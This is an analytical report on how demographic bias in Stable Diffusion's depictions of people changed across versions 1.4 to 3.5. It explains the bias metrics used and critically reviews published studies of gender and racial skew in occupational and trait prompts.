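# Demographic bias across diffusion model versions: whether newer releases reduce it or shift it

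## What changes when a diffusion model is updated, and how is demographic bias measured?

Text-to-image models produce pictures from written descriptions. Many are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in small steps. Stable Diffusion, a family of diffusion models from Stability AI and its research partners, is the best documented because its developers publish the trained models and anyone can run an old version beside a new one. Five generations, from 1.4 to 3.5, appeared between 2022 and 2024.

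Diffusion models often depict people in stereotyped ways. Researchers say a model has demographic bias when its depictions of people are skewed or stereotyped by gender, race, skin tone or a similar trait, judged against a stated reference. For example, a request for a photo of a pilot may return only men. Each new version, meaning a separately published model in a product line, can reduce such skews but can also introduce others. To find out which has happened, researchers need to know what the release changed and measure the bias in its images.

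### From prompt to picture

Developers train diffusion models on captioned images. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which compares Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, describes two stages. The first is an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image and the other rebuilds it. In version 2.1, the compressed form, or latent, has an eighth of the image's height and width and four values per cell, so a 512 × 512 pixel image shrinks from 786,432 colour values to 16,384 numbers.

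In the second stage the developers add noise to these latents and train a larger network to recognise it. The noisy latent at step t is

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where z₀ is the clean latent, ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as t grows, so that at the last step almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives z_t, the step number and the encoded caption, and has to estimate ε. Training reduces the squared error of that estimate.

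Generation runs the other way. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers that steer image generation. The program starts with a grid of pure noise. The network estimates the noise in it, the program removes a portion, and the cycle repeats, typically a few dozen times. The autoencoder's second half then expands the cleaned latent into a picture.

Versions 3 and 3.5 instead use rectified flow, which mixes image and noise along a straight line, z_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) adopted it partly because a straight path needs fewer steps, as they explain in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the technical report on version 3. *ConceptAttention* (2025), a paper on the inner workings of these networks, still calls them diffusion models for convenience, and the principle of going from noise to image is the same.

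The prompt "a photo of a nurse" specifies no gender or race, but a photograph of a face almost always shows signs of both. Which nurse appears depends on the random starting noise, so a hundred runs with different noise produce a hundred different nurses. The shares of women and men among them, or of Black, Asian and White faces, form a distribution that the user didn't request.

The distribution of a diffusion model's outputs depends largely on its training images. Podell, English and colleagues (2023) write in *SDXL*, the technical report on Stable Diffusion XL, that ideally a well-trained model's finished output "is distributed according to the data". If nine in ten training pictures with "nurse" in the caption show women, such a model would draw a woman about nine times in ten when asked for a nurse.

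Real systems depart from the ideal, and one departure is deliberate. In classifier-free guidance the network makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

D^w = (1 + w) · D(with prompt) − w · D(without prompt)

A larger guidance weight w ties the picture more closely to the prompt but, according to Podell and colleagues, reduces diversity. A rough calculation shows how that could affect demographics. Suppose 70% of the nurses a model generates without guidance are women, and half of the people it generates without a prompt are women. If guidance with w = 1 acted directly on those shares, it would weight women by 0.7² and men by 0.3², raising the share of women to 84%. Actual sampling only approximates this, but the direction is plausible, and it means that a model can be more skewed than its training data without any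 fault in the training. The text encoder may also introduce bias, since developers take it ready-made from earlier projects, along with any associations it has learned between occupations and kinds of people.

### What each release altered

Developers document a release in a model card, a short text that accompanies the model, and sometimes in a technical report. In *Stable Diffusion*, the version 1 card on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, developers Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser list each training run. They began with LAION-2B(en), a collection of web images with English captions. They then narrowed it to images of at least 512 pixels a side that had a good score from software that rates attractiveness and a low estimated chance of a watermark. They trained version 1.4 from version 1.2 for 225,000 more steps. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, version 1.5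 also started from 1.2 and was trained for 595,000 steps on the same final subset, so 1.4 and 1.5 are parallel versions more than successive ones.

For Stable Diffusion 2, Stability AI changed the text encoder and filtered the training data with a detector for sexual content. The cut-off was an estimated probability of 0.1 that an image is unsafe, according to the model card reproduced in Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*. For version 2.1, the developers trained the model for another 55,000 steps with the same cut-off, then for 155,000 steps with a cut-off of 0.98, which removes very few images.

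Later versions come with less documentation of their training data. Podell and colleagues describe XL's data as an "internal dataset" and chart the heights and widths of its images, but they don't say where the images came from or what the company filtered. For version 3, Esser and colleagues report filtering out sexual content, images with low aesthetic scores and duplicates. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* card adds quantities but no sources. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* covers training data in one sentence about synthetic data and filtered public data.

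The release dates of the last two generations come from SiliconANGLE's 22 October 2024 report on the launch of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Engadget's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 follows your prompts more closely*. The model sizes come from Stability AI's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, NVIDIA's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* and DeepInfra's *stabilityai/sd3.5-medium*.

| Version | Release | Disclosed training data and filters | Text encoders | Image network | Native resolution |
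|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 / 1.5 | August 2022 / 20 October 2022 | Subsets of LAION-2B(en); filters for size, aesthetics and watermarks; adult material present; no removal of duplicates | CLIP ViT-L | U-Net, 860 million parameters | 512 × 512 |
| 2.0 / 2.1 | November 2022 / 7 December 2022 | Subsets of LAION-5B; filter for sexual content at 0.1, looser (0.98) late in the training of 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | U-Net, 865 million | 768 × 768 |
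| XL | 26 July 2023 | "Internal dataset"; sources and filters undisclosed | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | U-Net, 2.6 billion | about 1024 × 1024 |
| 3 Medium | June 2024 | 1 billion images, synthetic and filtered public; then 30 million aesthetic and 3 million preference images; sources undisclosed | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG and T5-XXL | Multimodal diffusion transformer, 2 billion | about 1024 × 1024 |
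| 3.5 | 22 October 2024 (Large), 29 October 2024 (Medium) | Synthetic and filtered public data; quantities and sources undisclosed | The same as 3 Medium | Multimodal diffusion transformer, about 8 billion (Large) or 2.5 billion (Medium) | 1 megapixel (Large), 0.25 to 2 megapixels (Medium) |

CLIP and its open-source counterpart OpenCLIP learned from pairs of images and captions, while T5, a language model, learned from text alone. A U-Net processes an image at several scales. The transformer that replaced it in version 3 lets information pass in both directions between text and image.

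Papers that compare versions sometimes get these details wrong. Wu and colleagues list one text encoder for XL and give the width of the text input as 1,024 values for 1.5 and 512 for 2.1. Podell and colleagues, who built XL, report two encoders for it and widths of 768 for 1.5 and 1,024 for 2.1. Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, call XL the state-of-the-art Stable Diffusion model, although 3 Medium and 3.5 had come out the year before. Rombach and Esser's official model card is also inconsistent, with two entries for version 1.4 that give different step counts and different data. These errors do not change the bias measurements, but they can mislead anyone trying to explain them.

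A difference in bias between Stable Diffusion versions is hard to explain because each generation changed several components at once. Between 1.5 and 2.1, the developers replaced the text encoder, refiltered the training data and raised the resolution. For XL, they tripled the size of the U-Net, added a second text encoder and moved to a private dataset. They had discarded images below 512 pixels for 1.4 and 1.5, but for XL they kept small images and gave the network each image's original size, because they found that a 256-pixel minimum would exclude 39% of the data. If small web images show a different mix of people from large ones, that decision alone could change the demographic shares in the output, though nobody outside the company can check this.

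Version 3 brought a new kind of network and new captions. Esser and colleagues used a vision-language model, software that describes pictures in words, to rewrite half of the captions. A new caption may change what the model learns from the same image. If a picture that a website labelled "nurse" is now captioned "a woman in blue scrubs", the model no longer learns from it what a nurse looks like. Esser and colleagues also tuned the model on people's preferences between pairs of pictures. Version 3.5 includes more than one model. The developers warn, in the card that Replicate's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium* copies, that Medium learned from a different distribution of data than Large and may respond differently to the same prompt.

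Comparing outputs alone can show that the people in the images changed from one release to the next, but not which component caused the change.

### Three reference distributions

To call a set of pictures biased is to compare it with something, the reference distribution. Studies of image generators mostly choose among equal shares for every group, the shares in the actual workforce, and the shares in the model's training data. The choice can reverse a verdict. Suppose version A draws women in 90% of its pictures of nurses and version B in 75%, that 88% of working nurses are women, and that both versions learned from the same photographs of nurses, 75% of them showing women. (The figures are invented.)

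| Reference | Version A, 90% women | Version B, 75% women | Verdict on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, 50% | 40 points too many | 25 points too many | Better |
| Workforce, 88% | 2 points too many | 13 points too few | Worse |
| Training data, 75% | 15 points too many | No difference | Better; amplification gone |

Equal shares are the easiest to apply, since they need no outside data and stay fixed from one version to the next. Wu and colleagues use them, as do Fadahunsi, d'Aloisio and colleagues (2025) in *How Do Generative Models Draw a Software Engineer?*, which tests versions 2.1, XL and 3 Medium on software tasks. Fadahunsi and colleagues acknowledge that equal shares may not reflect reality, because the profession itself is skewed, but argue that image generators should not reinforce an existing imbalance. That is a view about what images should show, and a reader who wants them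 to depict the world as it is will not accept it.

Some readers would prefer to use workforce statistics, but these have problems too. They vary by country and year, and a prompt for "a nurse" specifies neither. They also don't cover prompts such as "an attractive person" or "a thug", which make up half of the trait and occupation prompts in the study by Wu and colleagues.

Comparing a model's output with its training data serves a narrower purpose, which is to separate the bias the model inherits from the bias it adds. Output more skewed than the training data shows bias amplification, though some researchers also use that term for output more skewed than the real population. CompVis, the research group behind version 1, wrote that the model "mirrors biases and (mis-)conceptions" in its training data. The model card for version 2.1 says that it "mirrors and exacerbates biases". Only a comparison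 with the training images could show whether a model mirrors or exacerbates their biases, and the images for XL and its successors are not available. This baseline also changes with every data update, so a new version's output can come closer to its own training data simply because the data have become more skewed.

Wilson and colleagues use three collections of real face photographs as a substitute, with 739, over 30,000 and over 70,000 pictures. These collections contain too few people with darker and yellower skin. Output that matches them would therefore be no more skewed than common research data, which is a modest standard.

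### The amount of bias and a shift in bias

With equal shares as the reference, a common measure is the mean absolute deviation, or MAD. For N groups with shares x₁ to x_N,

MAD = (1/N) × Σ |xᵢ − 1/N|

A value of 0 means even shares. If every picture shows the same group, MAD reaches its maximum of (2/N)(1 − 1/N), which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.278 for six. Gender and race scores are therefore on different scales. A score of 0.25 is half the maximum for two genders and nine-tenths of the maximum for six racial groups. Checking scores against the maximum also helps find misprints. Wu and colleagues list a race MAD of 0.500 for "seductive person" in version 2.1, where 96.4% of the faces are White, but their formula gives about 0.27.

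MAD has to be calculated for each prompt and then averaged, because pooling the pictures can hide bias. If a model draws only female nurses and only male pilots, in equal numbers, the MAD is 0 over the pooled pictures but 0.5, the maximum, when averaged over the two prompts.

Fadahunsi and colleagues measure the amount of bias by the gap between groups' shares instead. For gender, they use the gap between the male and female shares, which is exactly twice the MAD, so a gap of 0.6 equals a MAD of 0.3. For ethnicity, they use the gap between the largest and smallest groups, ignoring the groups in between. Four groups split 60/20/20/0 percent therefore have the same gap, 0.6, as four groups split 60/40/0/0, even though the second split is less even. MAD does distinguish them, at 0.175 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

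All these measures give the amount of bias, or how far one version's outputs lie from the reference, but not which group is most represented. Suppose three groups' shares for some prompt are 80/10/10 in the old version and 10/80/10 in the new one. MAD is 0.311 for both versions, even though the stereotype has moved from the first group to the second. This is a shift in bias, meaning a change in which group a prompt is associated with, whether or not the amount of bias changes.

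Total variation distance makes the change visible, because it compares the two versions directly and needs no ideal. For shares pᵢ in the old version and qᵢ in the new one,

TV = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

In the example this is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7 + 0) = 0.7, so seven in ten of one version's pictures would have to change group to match the other version's output.

A large distance can also result from a reduction in bias rather than a shift. If group shares change from 80/10/10 to 60/20/20, the distance is 0.2 and MAD falls from 0.311 to 0.178, but the first group still leads, so this is a reduction. Distinguishing the two requires knowing the amount of bias in each version, the distance between the versions, and which group leads. MAD multiplied by N/2 is the total variation distance from equal shares, so the amount of bias cannot change if the distance between versions is zero, but the distance can be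 large even when the amount is unchanged.

Wu and colleagues print the leading group and its share beside every MAD value, so they could report that several negative traits had moved from one non-White group to another. Small differences in such tables may be due to chance. The team generated 50 pictures per prompt, and with that many, even a perfectly balanced model would show an average gender MAD of about 0.06.

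### What the labels record

To calculate each group's share of the images, researchers first have to sort the faces into groups. With thousands of images, they leave most of the sorting to attribute classifiers, software that labels the apparent gender or race of a face. A label records how a face looks to the software or to an annotator, and it cannot be checked against a person's actual identity because the people in the images do not exist.

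Classifiers label gender fairly consistently, but race much less so. Wu and colleagues ran two gender classifiers, which agreed on 91.88% of the images, and two race classifiers with six categories, which agreed on only 55.75%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.83 for gender and 0.41 for race. Two people labelled the disputed images, and a majority vote decided. The team discarded the images that stayed unresolved, which were 3.5% for gender and 6.7% for race. The race figures therefore depend much more on human judgement than the gender figures do.

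Fadahunsi and colleagues used BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, to label each picture by gender and ethnicity. They checked 534 of the 6,720 pictures by hand and found its answers were right 97 to 100% of the time for gender and 91 to 100% for ethnicity, depending on the version and the prompt. Using broader ethnic categories than Wu and colleagues probably helped. Fadahunsi and colleagues count Indian faces as Asian and Hispanic faces as White, while Wu and colleagues keep separate groups for both, so the two studies can classify the same picture differently.

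Both teams use only two gender categories, reasoning that no other gender can be reliably identified from a face. They therefore count an androgynous figure as male or female, or exclude it. If a new version generated more such figures, neither MAD nor total variation distance would capture the change.

Wilson and colleagues measure skin colour instead of assigning racial labels. Their software finds the skin in each picture, discards pictures where skin covers less than a tenth of the area, and converts the colours to a scale on which equal distances look about equally different to the human eye. They then measure lightness and a hue that runs from red to yellow. Wu and colleagues had rejected skin colour because it depends on lighting, varies widely within any racial group and reduces race to one dimension. Wilson and colleagues limit the effect of lighting by asking for daylight and a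 neutral background in every prompt, and they add hue as a second dimension. Variation within racial groups is not a flaw in their method, because they treat skin tone as a ground for discrimination in its own right rather than as a substitute for race.

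## What changed between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL?

From late 2022 to mid-2023, Stable Diffusion's pictures of people at work became more skewed by gender with each version tested. Racial bias changed little on average, but some negative stereotypes moved from one non-White group to another. Most of this evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who were the first to set out to track bias across updates, though a narrower comparison appeared a year earlier. Newer models have since replaced every model in both studies.

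### Versions 1.4 and 2

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) compared Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL·E 2. They prompted each model for a "photo portrait" of someone in each profession on a list from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (146 professions in the final version of the study). They did not want to assign a gender or ethnicity to people who do not exist, so they measured bias in two less direct ways.

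One method used software to caption the images, then counted the captions that mentioned a woman or a man. Of the captions that mentioned a gender, 38.0% mentioned a woman for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33.5% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20.0% for DALL·E 2. Women make up an average of 47.0% of the US workforce in the same professions. A different program, which answered a question about each person's appearance, gave similar figures of 37.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%.

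The other way was to group pictures by visual similarity. The researchers first generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named a gender, an ethnicity or both, and had software sort them into clusters. They then assigned each picture of a profession to the nearest cluster. No picture gets a label this way, but if a cluster consists mostly of pictures requested as "Black woman", it is fairly clear what a new picture in it looks like. They measured the variety of the profession pictures by their entropy,

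H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pictures in cluster i. With twelve clusters, H is 0 if all the pictures fall into one and 3.58 if they spread evenly. Version 1.4 scored 2.30, version 2 scored 1.86 and DALL·E 2 scored 1.36. Those scores correspond to about 4.9, 3.6 and 2.6 evenly filled clusters. When the prompts did name gender and ethnicity, all three systems scored about 3.4. Version 2 could therefore still produce as wide a range of people as 1.4, but its defaults had narrowed.

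The largest cluster, which came mainly from prompts for White men or for people of unspecified gender and ethnicity, held 47.1% of the profession pictures from version 1.4 and 58.2% of those from version 2. Luccioni and colleagues also divided the professions into fifths by the share of women in the workforce. The share of pictures in clusters linked to the word "woman" fell most in the middle fifth, where 47.1% of workers are women. It dropped from 32.2% to 23.1% there, and from 83.0% to 78.3% in the fifth with the highest share of women. The share in clusters linked to "Black" changed much less. In the professions with the highest share of Black workers (22.1% on average), it fell from 16.8% to 16.1%.

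Wilson and colleagues later summed up these findings as slightly worse gender bias and less visual variety in version 2, although they gave the older version as 1.5 instead of 1.4. The comparison covers only one update and omits traits such as "poor" or "criminal", where a change in the associated group matters most.

### The test of three versions

In a 2024 computer security conference paper, Wu and colleagues measured bias and also how often each version produced sexual, violent or otherwise unsafe images. On prompts likely to produce such images, the average unsafe share fell from 20.9% in version 1.5 to 14.4% in 2.1 and 11.3% in XL. They wanted to know whether bias had also improved.

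For the main bias test they chose ten occupations and ten descriptions of traits or behaviour, such as "emotional person", "poor person" and "thug". None of them specifies a gender or race. They generated 50 images per prompt with each version, 3,000 in all. (The text of the study gives the prompt as "a photo of the face of" the person, while the tables leave out "the face of".)

FairFace and MiVOLO classified gender, and FairFace and DeepFace classified race. The race classifiers agreed on only 55.75% of images, so people had to settle about 1,300 of the 3,000 race labels, compared with about 240 of the gender labels.

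The team discarded images that stayed in dispute, and some prompts lost far more than others. The reported Black share for "person stealing" in version 2.1 was 38.7%, which must mean 12 of 31 faces, because no other count from a sample of 50 or fewer gives that figure. Most prompts had between 43 and 50 usable images.

### Gender

Across the ten occupations, the average gender MAD rose from 0.417 in version 1.5 to 0.456 in 2.1 and 0.490 in XL, close to the maximum of 0.5. The more common gender in each occupation accounted for an average of 91.7% of the faces in version 1.5, 95.6% in 2.1 and 99.0% in XL.

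| Occupation | Men in 1.5 | Men in 2.1 | Men in XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight attendant | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nurse | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Housekeeper | 2.0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Cook | 55.1% | 71.7% | 100% |
| Pilot | 84.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Chef | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Taxi driver | 95.6% | 100% | 100% |
| CEO | 98.0% | 90.7% | 100% |
| Firefighter | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Software developer | 98.0% | 100% | 92.3% |
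| Average gender MAD | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.490 |

Wu and colleagues stress that only two of the ten occupations showed a single gender in version 1.5, while eight did in XL. The count is correct, but it makes the change look larger than it was. In version 1.5, 49 of 50 faces were already the same gender for housekeepers, CEOs, firefighters and software developers. Most of the increase also came with version 2.1, in which seven occupations showed a single gender.

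"Cook" changed far more than any other occupation, from 55.1% men in version 1.5 to 71.7% in 2.1 and 100% in XL. Chance can't explain a change that large, even with samples of this size. "Cook" alone accounts for about 60% of the rise in the average MAD. Without it, the averages for the other nine occupations are 0.458, 0.483 and 0.489, a much smaller rise with almost no change between 2.1 and XL, partly because most of these occupations were already almost as skewed as they could be. A list with more mixed occupations would have been a better test of the size of the trend. Luccioni and colleagues found that women's representation fell most in mixed professions, which suggests that such a list might have shown a steeper decline in women's share.

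For the trait prompts, the average gender MAD fell from 0.391 in version 1.5 to 0.357 in 2.1, then rose to 0.411 in XL, the most skewed of the three. Some of the individual values are wrong. The printed MADs for "person stealing" in 2.1 and XL, 0.306 and 0.237, are copies of those for "poor person". The male shares of 86.5% and 91.9% give 0.365 and 0.419 instead. For "seductive person" in 2.1, the printed MAD is 0.500, but 95.1% women gives 0.451. The printed averages match the corrected values, so the errors seem to be in the individual cells only.

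MAD can fall even when a bias reverses direction. The faces for "emotional person" went from 87.2% female in version 1.5 to 18.5% in 2.1 and 65.9% in XL, all within nine months of releases. MAD fell at each step, from 0.372 to 0.315 to 0.159, even though the skew switched from female to male and back. A product upgraded from version 1.5 to 2.1 would have had the opposite stereotype for this prompt.

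Other researchers have also found XL heavily skewed by gender. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, generated 10,000 XL images for each of 32 professions. Women made up 99.3% of the nurses, 0.5% of the pilots, 0.2% of the chefs and none of the firefighters. Wu and colleagues had found almost exactly the same shares with 50 images per profession. AlDahoul and colleagues did not test earlier versions, so their work supports the figures for XL but not the trend. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four versions and found that XL had the highest share of men.

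### Race

The averages for race show no clear trend. Over the ten traits, the average race MAD fell slightly, from 0.170 to 0.157 and then 0.154. Over the occupations, it rose from 0.162 to 0.185 and then fell to 0.166. These printed values tend to be too low because they do not follow the study's formula. For example, software developers in version 1.5 were all White, which should give the maximum of 0.278, but the printed value is 0.250. With differences this small and an error of that size, the averages are weak evidence for judging whether any version was better than another.

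Results for individual prompts changed much more. The study reports too few group shares to calculate the exact total variation distance between two versions, but the distance is at least as large as the change in any single group's share. The last column below gives this lower limit.

| Prompt | 1.5 | 2.1 | XL | Minimum change, 1.5 to XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thug | Black, 98.0% | Black, 79.5% | Black, 86.0% | 12 points |
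| Terrorist | Middle Eastern, 82.0% | Middle Eastern, 66.7% | Middle Eastern, 66.7% | 15 points |
| Person stealing | Black, 70.5% | Black, 38.7% | Black, 42.5% | 28 points |
| Poor person | Black, 46.8% | Black, 57.1% | Asian, 70.5% | 45 points |
| Illegal person | Latino, 89.6% | Black, 62.8% | Asian, 67.3% | 67 points |
| Taxi driver | White, 30.2% | Latino, 31.0% | Asian, 68.1% | 47 points |
| Housekeeper | Asian, 66.0% | White, 87.0% | Asian, 73.5% | 8 points |
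| Seductive person | White, 85.7% | White, 96.4% | Asian, 77.1% | 63 points |

For three of the five negative traits, the largest group stayed the same in all three versions. It was Black people for "thug" and "person stealing" and Middle Eastern people for "terrorist." For "poor person," the largest group changed from Black to Asian, with the Asian share rising from 25.5% in version 1.5 to 70.5% in XL. For "illegal person," it changed at both updates, from Latino to Black and then to Asian. White people almost never appeared for these traits, making up at most about 2% of the faces for "poor person" in any version, while "attractive person" stayed around 70% White.

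Wu and colleagues also count taxi drivers and housekeepers among the shifts towards Asian people. The evidence for taxi drivers is strong. They were the most racially mixed of the ten occupations in version 1.5, and the share of Asian faces rose from 20.9% in that version to 68.1% in XL. The evidence for housekeepers is weaker. Their Asian share was 66.0% in version 1.5 and 73.5% in XL, a difference of about four faces in 50, which could easily be chance. Version 2.1 had made housekeepers White, so XL mostly returned to an older stereotype.

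The people depicted for "seductive person" went from overwhelmingly White in versions 1.5 and 2.1 to 77.1% Asian in XL, a larger shift than for any negative trait except "illegal person". Wu and colleagues concentrate on stereotypes that moved from one non-White group to another, but this sexualised description moved from White to Asian people.

### Less bias by one measure, but a different group

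"Illegal person" is the clearest case of a bias score improving while the stereotype shifted. The reported race MAD fell from 0.222 in version 1.5 to 0.126 in 2.1, then rose to 0.147 in XL, about a third lower than in 1.5.

Because the printed race values are unreliable, it is safer to recalculate them from the shares. Groups above an equal share and groups below it deviate by the same total amount, so MAD for six groups can be written as

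MAD = ⅓ × (sum of the amounts by which groups exceed 1/6)

In version 1.5, Latino faces made up 89.6%. No other group could exceed one sixth, because only 10.4% remained, so MAD is ⅓ × (0.896 − 0.167) = 0.243. In XL, Asian faces made up 67.3%, and the study does not give the split of the remaining 32.7%. If no other group exceeded one sixth, MAD is 0.169. If all the remaining faces belonged to one group, it is 0.222. XL was therefore less skewed than version 1.5, but the size of the improvement is uncertain and could be small.

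None of the "illegal person" faces in version 1.5 were Asian, but 67.3% of those in XL were, so the total variation distance between the two versions is at least 0.67. Both updates contributed to the change. The Black share rose from at most 10.4% in 1.5 to 62.8% in 2.1, so at least 52 percentage points of the distribution shifted in the first update. That left an Asian share of at most 37.2% in 2.1, so at least 30 points shifted between 2.1 and XL.

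XL comes closer to equal shares across groups than version 1.5, but over two updates the stereotyped group changed from Latino to Black to Asian people. A developer who found the bias against Latino people in version 1.5 and checked only for that bias in XL would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Results for "poor person" got worse by both measures. Based on the reported shares, the race MAD was between 0.130 and 0.167 in version 1.5 and between 0.179 and 0.222 in XL. XL's distribution was more lopsided, and a different group had the largest share.

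### Did XL really associate poverty with Asian people?

A larger test of XL contradicts part of this result. AlDahoul and colleagues used the same six racial categories and generated 10,000 images for each of eight attributes. Most of the faces for "poor" were Black, not Asian. Most of the faces for "criminal" were also Black. Both studies found that Middle Eastern faces were the most common for "terrorist", and AlDahoul and colleagues found no White faces for that attribute.

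Chance cannot explain the disagreement about poverty in the 10,000-image sample, and it is unlikely to explain it in the smaller one, where 70.5% of faces were Asian. However, the two studies used different prompts and classifiers. AlDahoul and colleagues asked for a sharp, high-quality close-up headshot of a person looking at the camera, while Wu and colleagues simply asked for a photo. Until someone tests both sets of prompts with the same classifiers, the shift of "poor person" towards Asian faces is best treated as specific to one wording. Both studies found the broader pattern that XL associates negative traits almost entirely with non-White groups.

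Wu and colleagues suggest that the shifts occurred because XL's developers added many images of Asian people with stereotypical features to the training data. They mostly present this as speculation, but sometimes write as if it were established, for instance when they say that new datasets led to the shifts. They could not check the explanation because XL's training data is private.

The simplest form of the guess also fits poorly with other results. If XL had just learned from many more pictures of Asian people, it should show them more often for prompts in general. AlDahoul and colleagues found only 3% Asian faces among 10,000 XL images of "a photo of a person". Gupta and Brown found that the Asian share across 20 occupations fell from 18.0% in version 1.5 to 13.3% in XL. Neither result rules out a narrower version of the guess, in which the new pictures linked Asian people specifically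 to poverty, illegality or low-paid work.

### Prompts that name an identity

The prompts so far leave race and gender open, but Wu and colleagues also tried prompts that specify who is in the picture, to see whether the surroundings were stereotyped. They asked for "an African man" alone and then with his car, his house or his kitchen, again with 50 images per prompt and version. They looked for signs of poverty such as malnutrition, worn clothing and inadequate housing, and reported the same stereotypes in all three versions, including dilapidated buildings and men in poor clothes.

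The team inspected these images by eye and did not count how many showed each sign, so this part of the study cannot reveal a modest improvement or decline between versions. They did measure a related set of pictures of kitchens, front doors and beds. In every version, objects requested without a location looked most like those requested "in North America" and least like those requested "in Africa".

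XL did better than earlier versions when the prompt contradicted a stereotype. Earlier researchers had found that adding the word "fancy" did not stop an early version of Stable Diffusion from showing African people in poverty. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with "a photo of an African and his fancy house". Versions 1.5 and 2.1 still produced poor people and run-down houses. XL could produce well-dressed men with sophisticated houses in a recognisably local style. It also did so with "Congolese" or "Zimbabwean" in place of "African", but "Ethiopian" still led to stereotypical pictures.

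Wu and colleagues credit XL's stronger text encoding and larger network, which is plausible, since a model that follows prompts more closely should also follow the word "fancy" more closely. But this helps only users who notice the stereotype and ask for something else, because the default output for "an African man and his house" had not changed. Luccioni and colleagues had found a similar pattern in version 2, which could depict a wide range of people on request but showed a narrower range than version 1.4 when the prompt didn't specify whom to show.

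Wu and colleagues did not find the same improvement in the next model they tried, Stable Cascade, which Stability AI released on 12 February 2024 and which uses a different design from XL. Its pictures of African men and their houses showed the same signs of poverty, even when the prompt included "fancy".

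## Did Stable Diffusion 3 and later models reverse the trend?

Stable Diffusion 3 and later models only partly reversed the trend. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generates fewer men than XL, but nearly all of the change is in jobs that women mostly hold. Its images of engineers, pilots and firefighters still almost always show men. Version 3.5 barely differs from XL in the most controlled comparison of the two, which covered gender in hospital jobs. Results on race differ between studies. White faces became slightly more common across a range of occupations, but Asian faces overtook them in pictures of software engineers.

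### Four versions and twenty occupations

Gupta and Brown made the longest comparison of who appears by default, giving the same prompts to versions 1.5, 2.1, XL and 3 Medium. They chose ten occupations historically dominated by men, such as surgeon and mechanic, and ten historically dominated by women, such as librarian and florist. They phrased each request in five ways, such as "a photo of a surgeon" and "a headshot of a surgeon", and generated 20 images per phrasing, for 100 images per occupation and version and 8,000 in all. They used DeepFace to label the gender and race of each face, and compared the share of women with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

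| Measure | 1.5 | 2.1 | XL | 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's share of images | 77.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| Mean stereotype score (0 to 50) | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
| Women's share minus workforce share, all jobs | −27.1 points | −27.6 points | −31.2 points | −20.4 points |
| The same, historically female jobs only | −41.1 points | −39.8 points | −45.9 points | −26.0 points |
| White share of images | 56.7% | 57.1% | 60.7% | 62.0% |
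| Sensitivity to phrasing | 9.6 points | 12.0 points | 12.0 points | 13.3 points |

The stereotype score is the distance between men's share and 50%, calculated for each occupation and then averaged. It equals the gender MAD multiplied by 100.

These measures disagree about version 3. It has the lowest share of men and comes closest to the workforce, but its stereotype score is no better than that of version 1.5. The reason is that an occupation with a female majority lowers the overall share of men but still adds to the stereotype score. If M is the average excess of men over 50% and W the average excess of women over 50%, both taken over all 20 occupations, then

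men's share − 50 = M − W

stereotype score = M + W

Solving these for the reported figures, M fell from about 28 in version 1.5 to 24.6 in 3 Medium, while W rose from about 1 to 4.5. Version 3 therefore has less male skew and more female skew, and the two changes cancel out, leaving the same amount of bias relative to equal shares as in 2022. The new female majorities are a correction if the benchmark is instead a workforce in which women hold about 81% of the historically female jobs.

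In the historically female jobs, men's share fell from 65.5% in XL to 45.2% in 3 Medium. In the historically male jobs, the reported averages imply a fall from 96.5% to only 95.0%. Teachers had been 76 to 83% male in the three earlier versions and social workers 71 to 80%, but in 3 Medium both were 45% male, too close to half for 100 images to show which gender is more common. Cleaners were 92% male in 3 Medium, their highest male share in any version.

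Men made up 80 to 88% of the pilots generated by earlier versions of Stable Diffusion and 98% of those generated by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown call this a notable regression, which it is if the goal is equal shares of men and women. Compared with actual US pilots, 91% of whom are men, the earlier versions underrepresented men by 3 to 11 percentage points and 3 Medium overrepresented them by 7.

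The share of White faces rose with every version, by 5.3 percentage points in total. With 2,000 images per version, sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise, but labelling error could. In the study by Wu and colleagues, DeepFace's race labels often differed from those of another classifier, and Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace's gender labels by hand but not its race labels. Across all four versions, Black faces made up 9.7% of images and Indian faces made up 0.7%.

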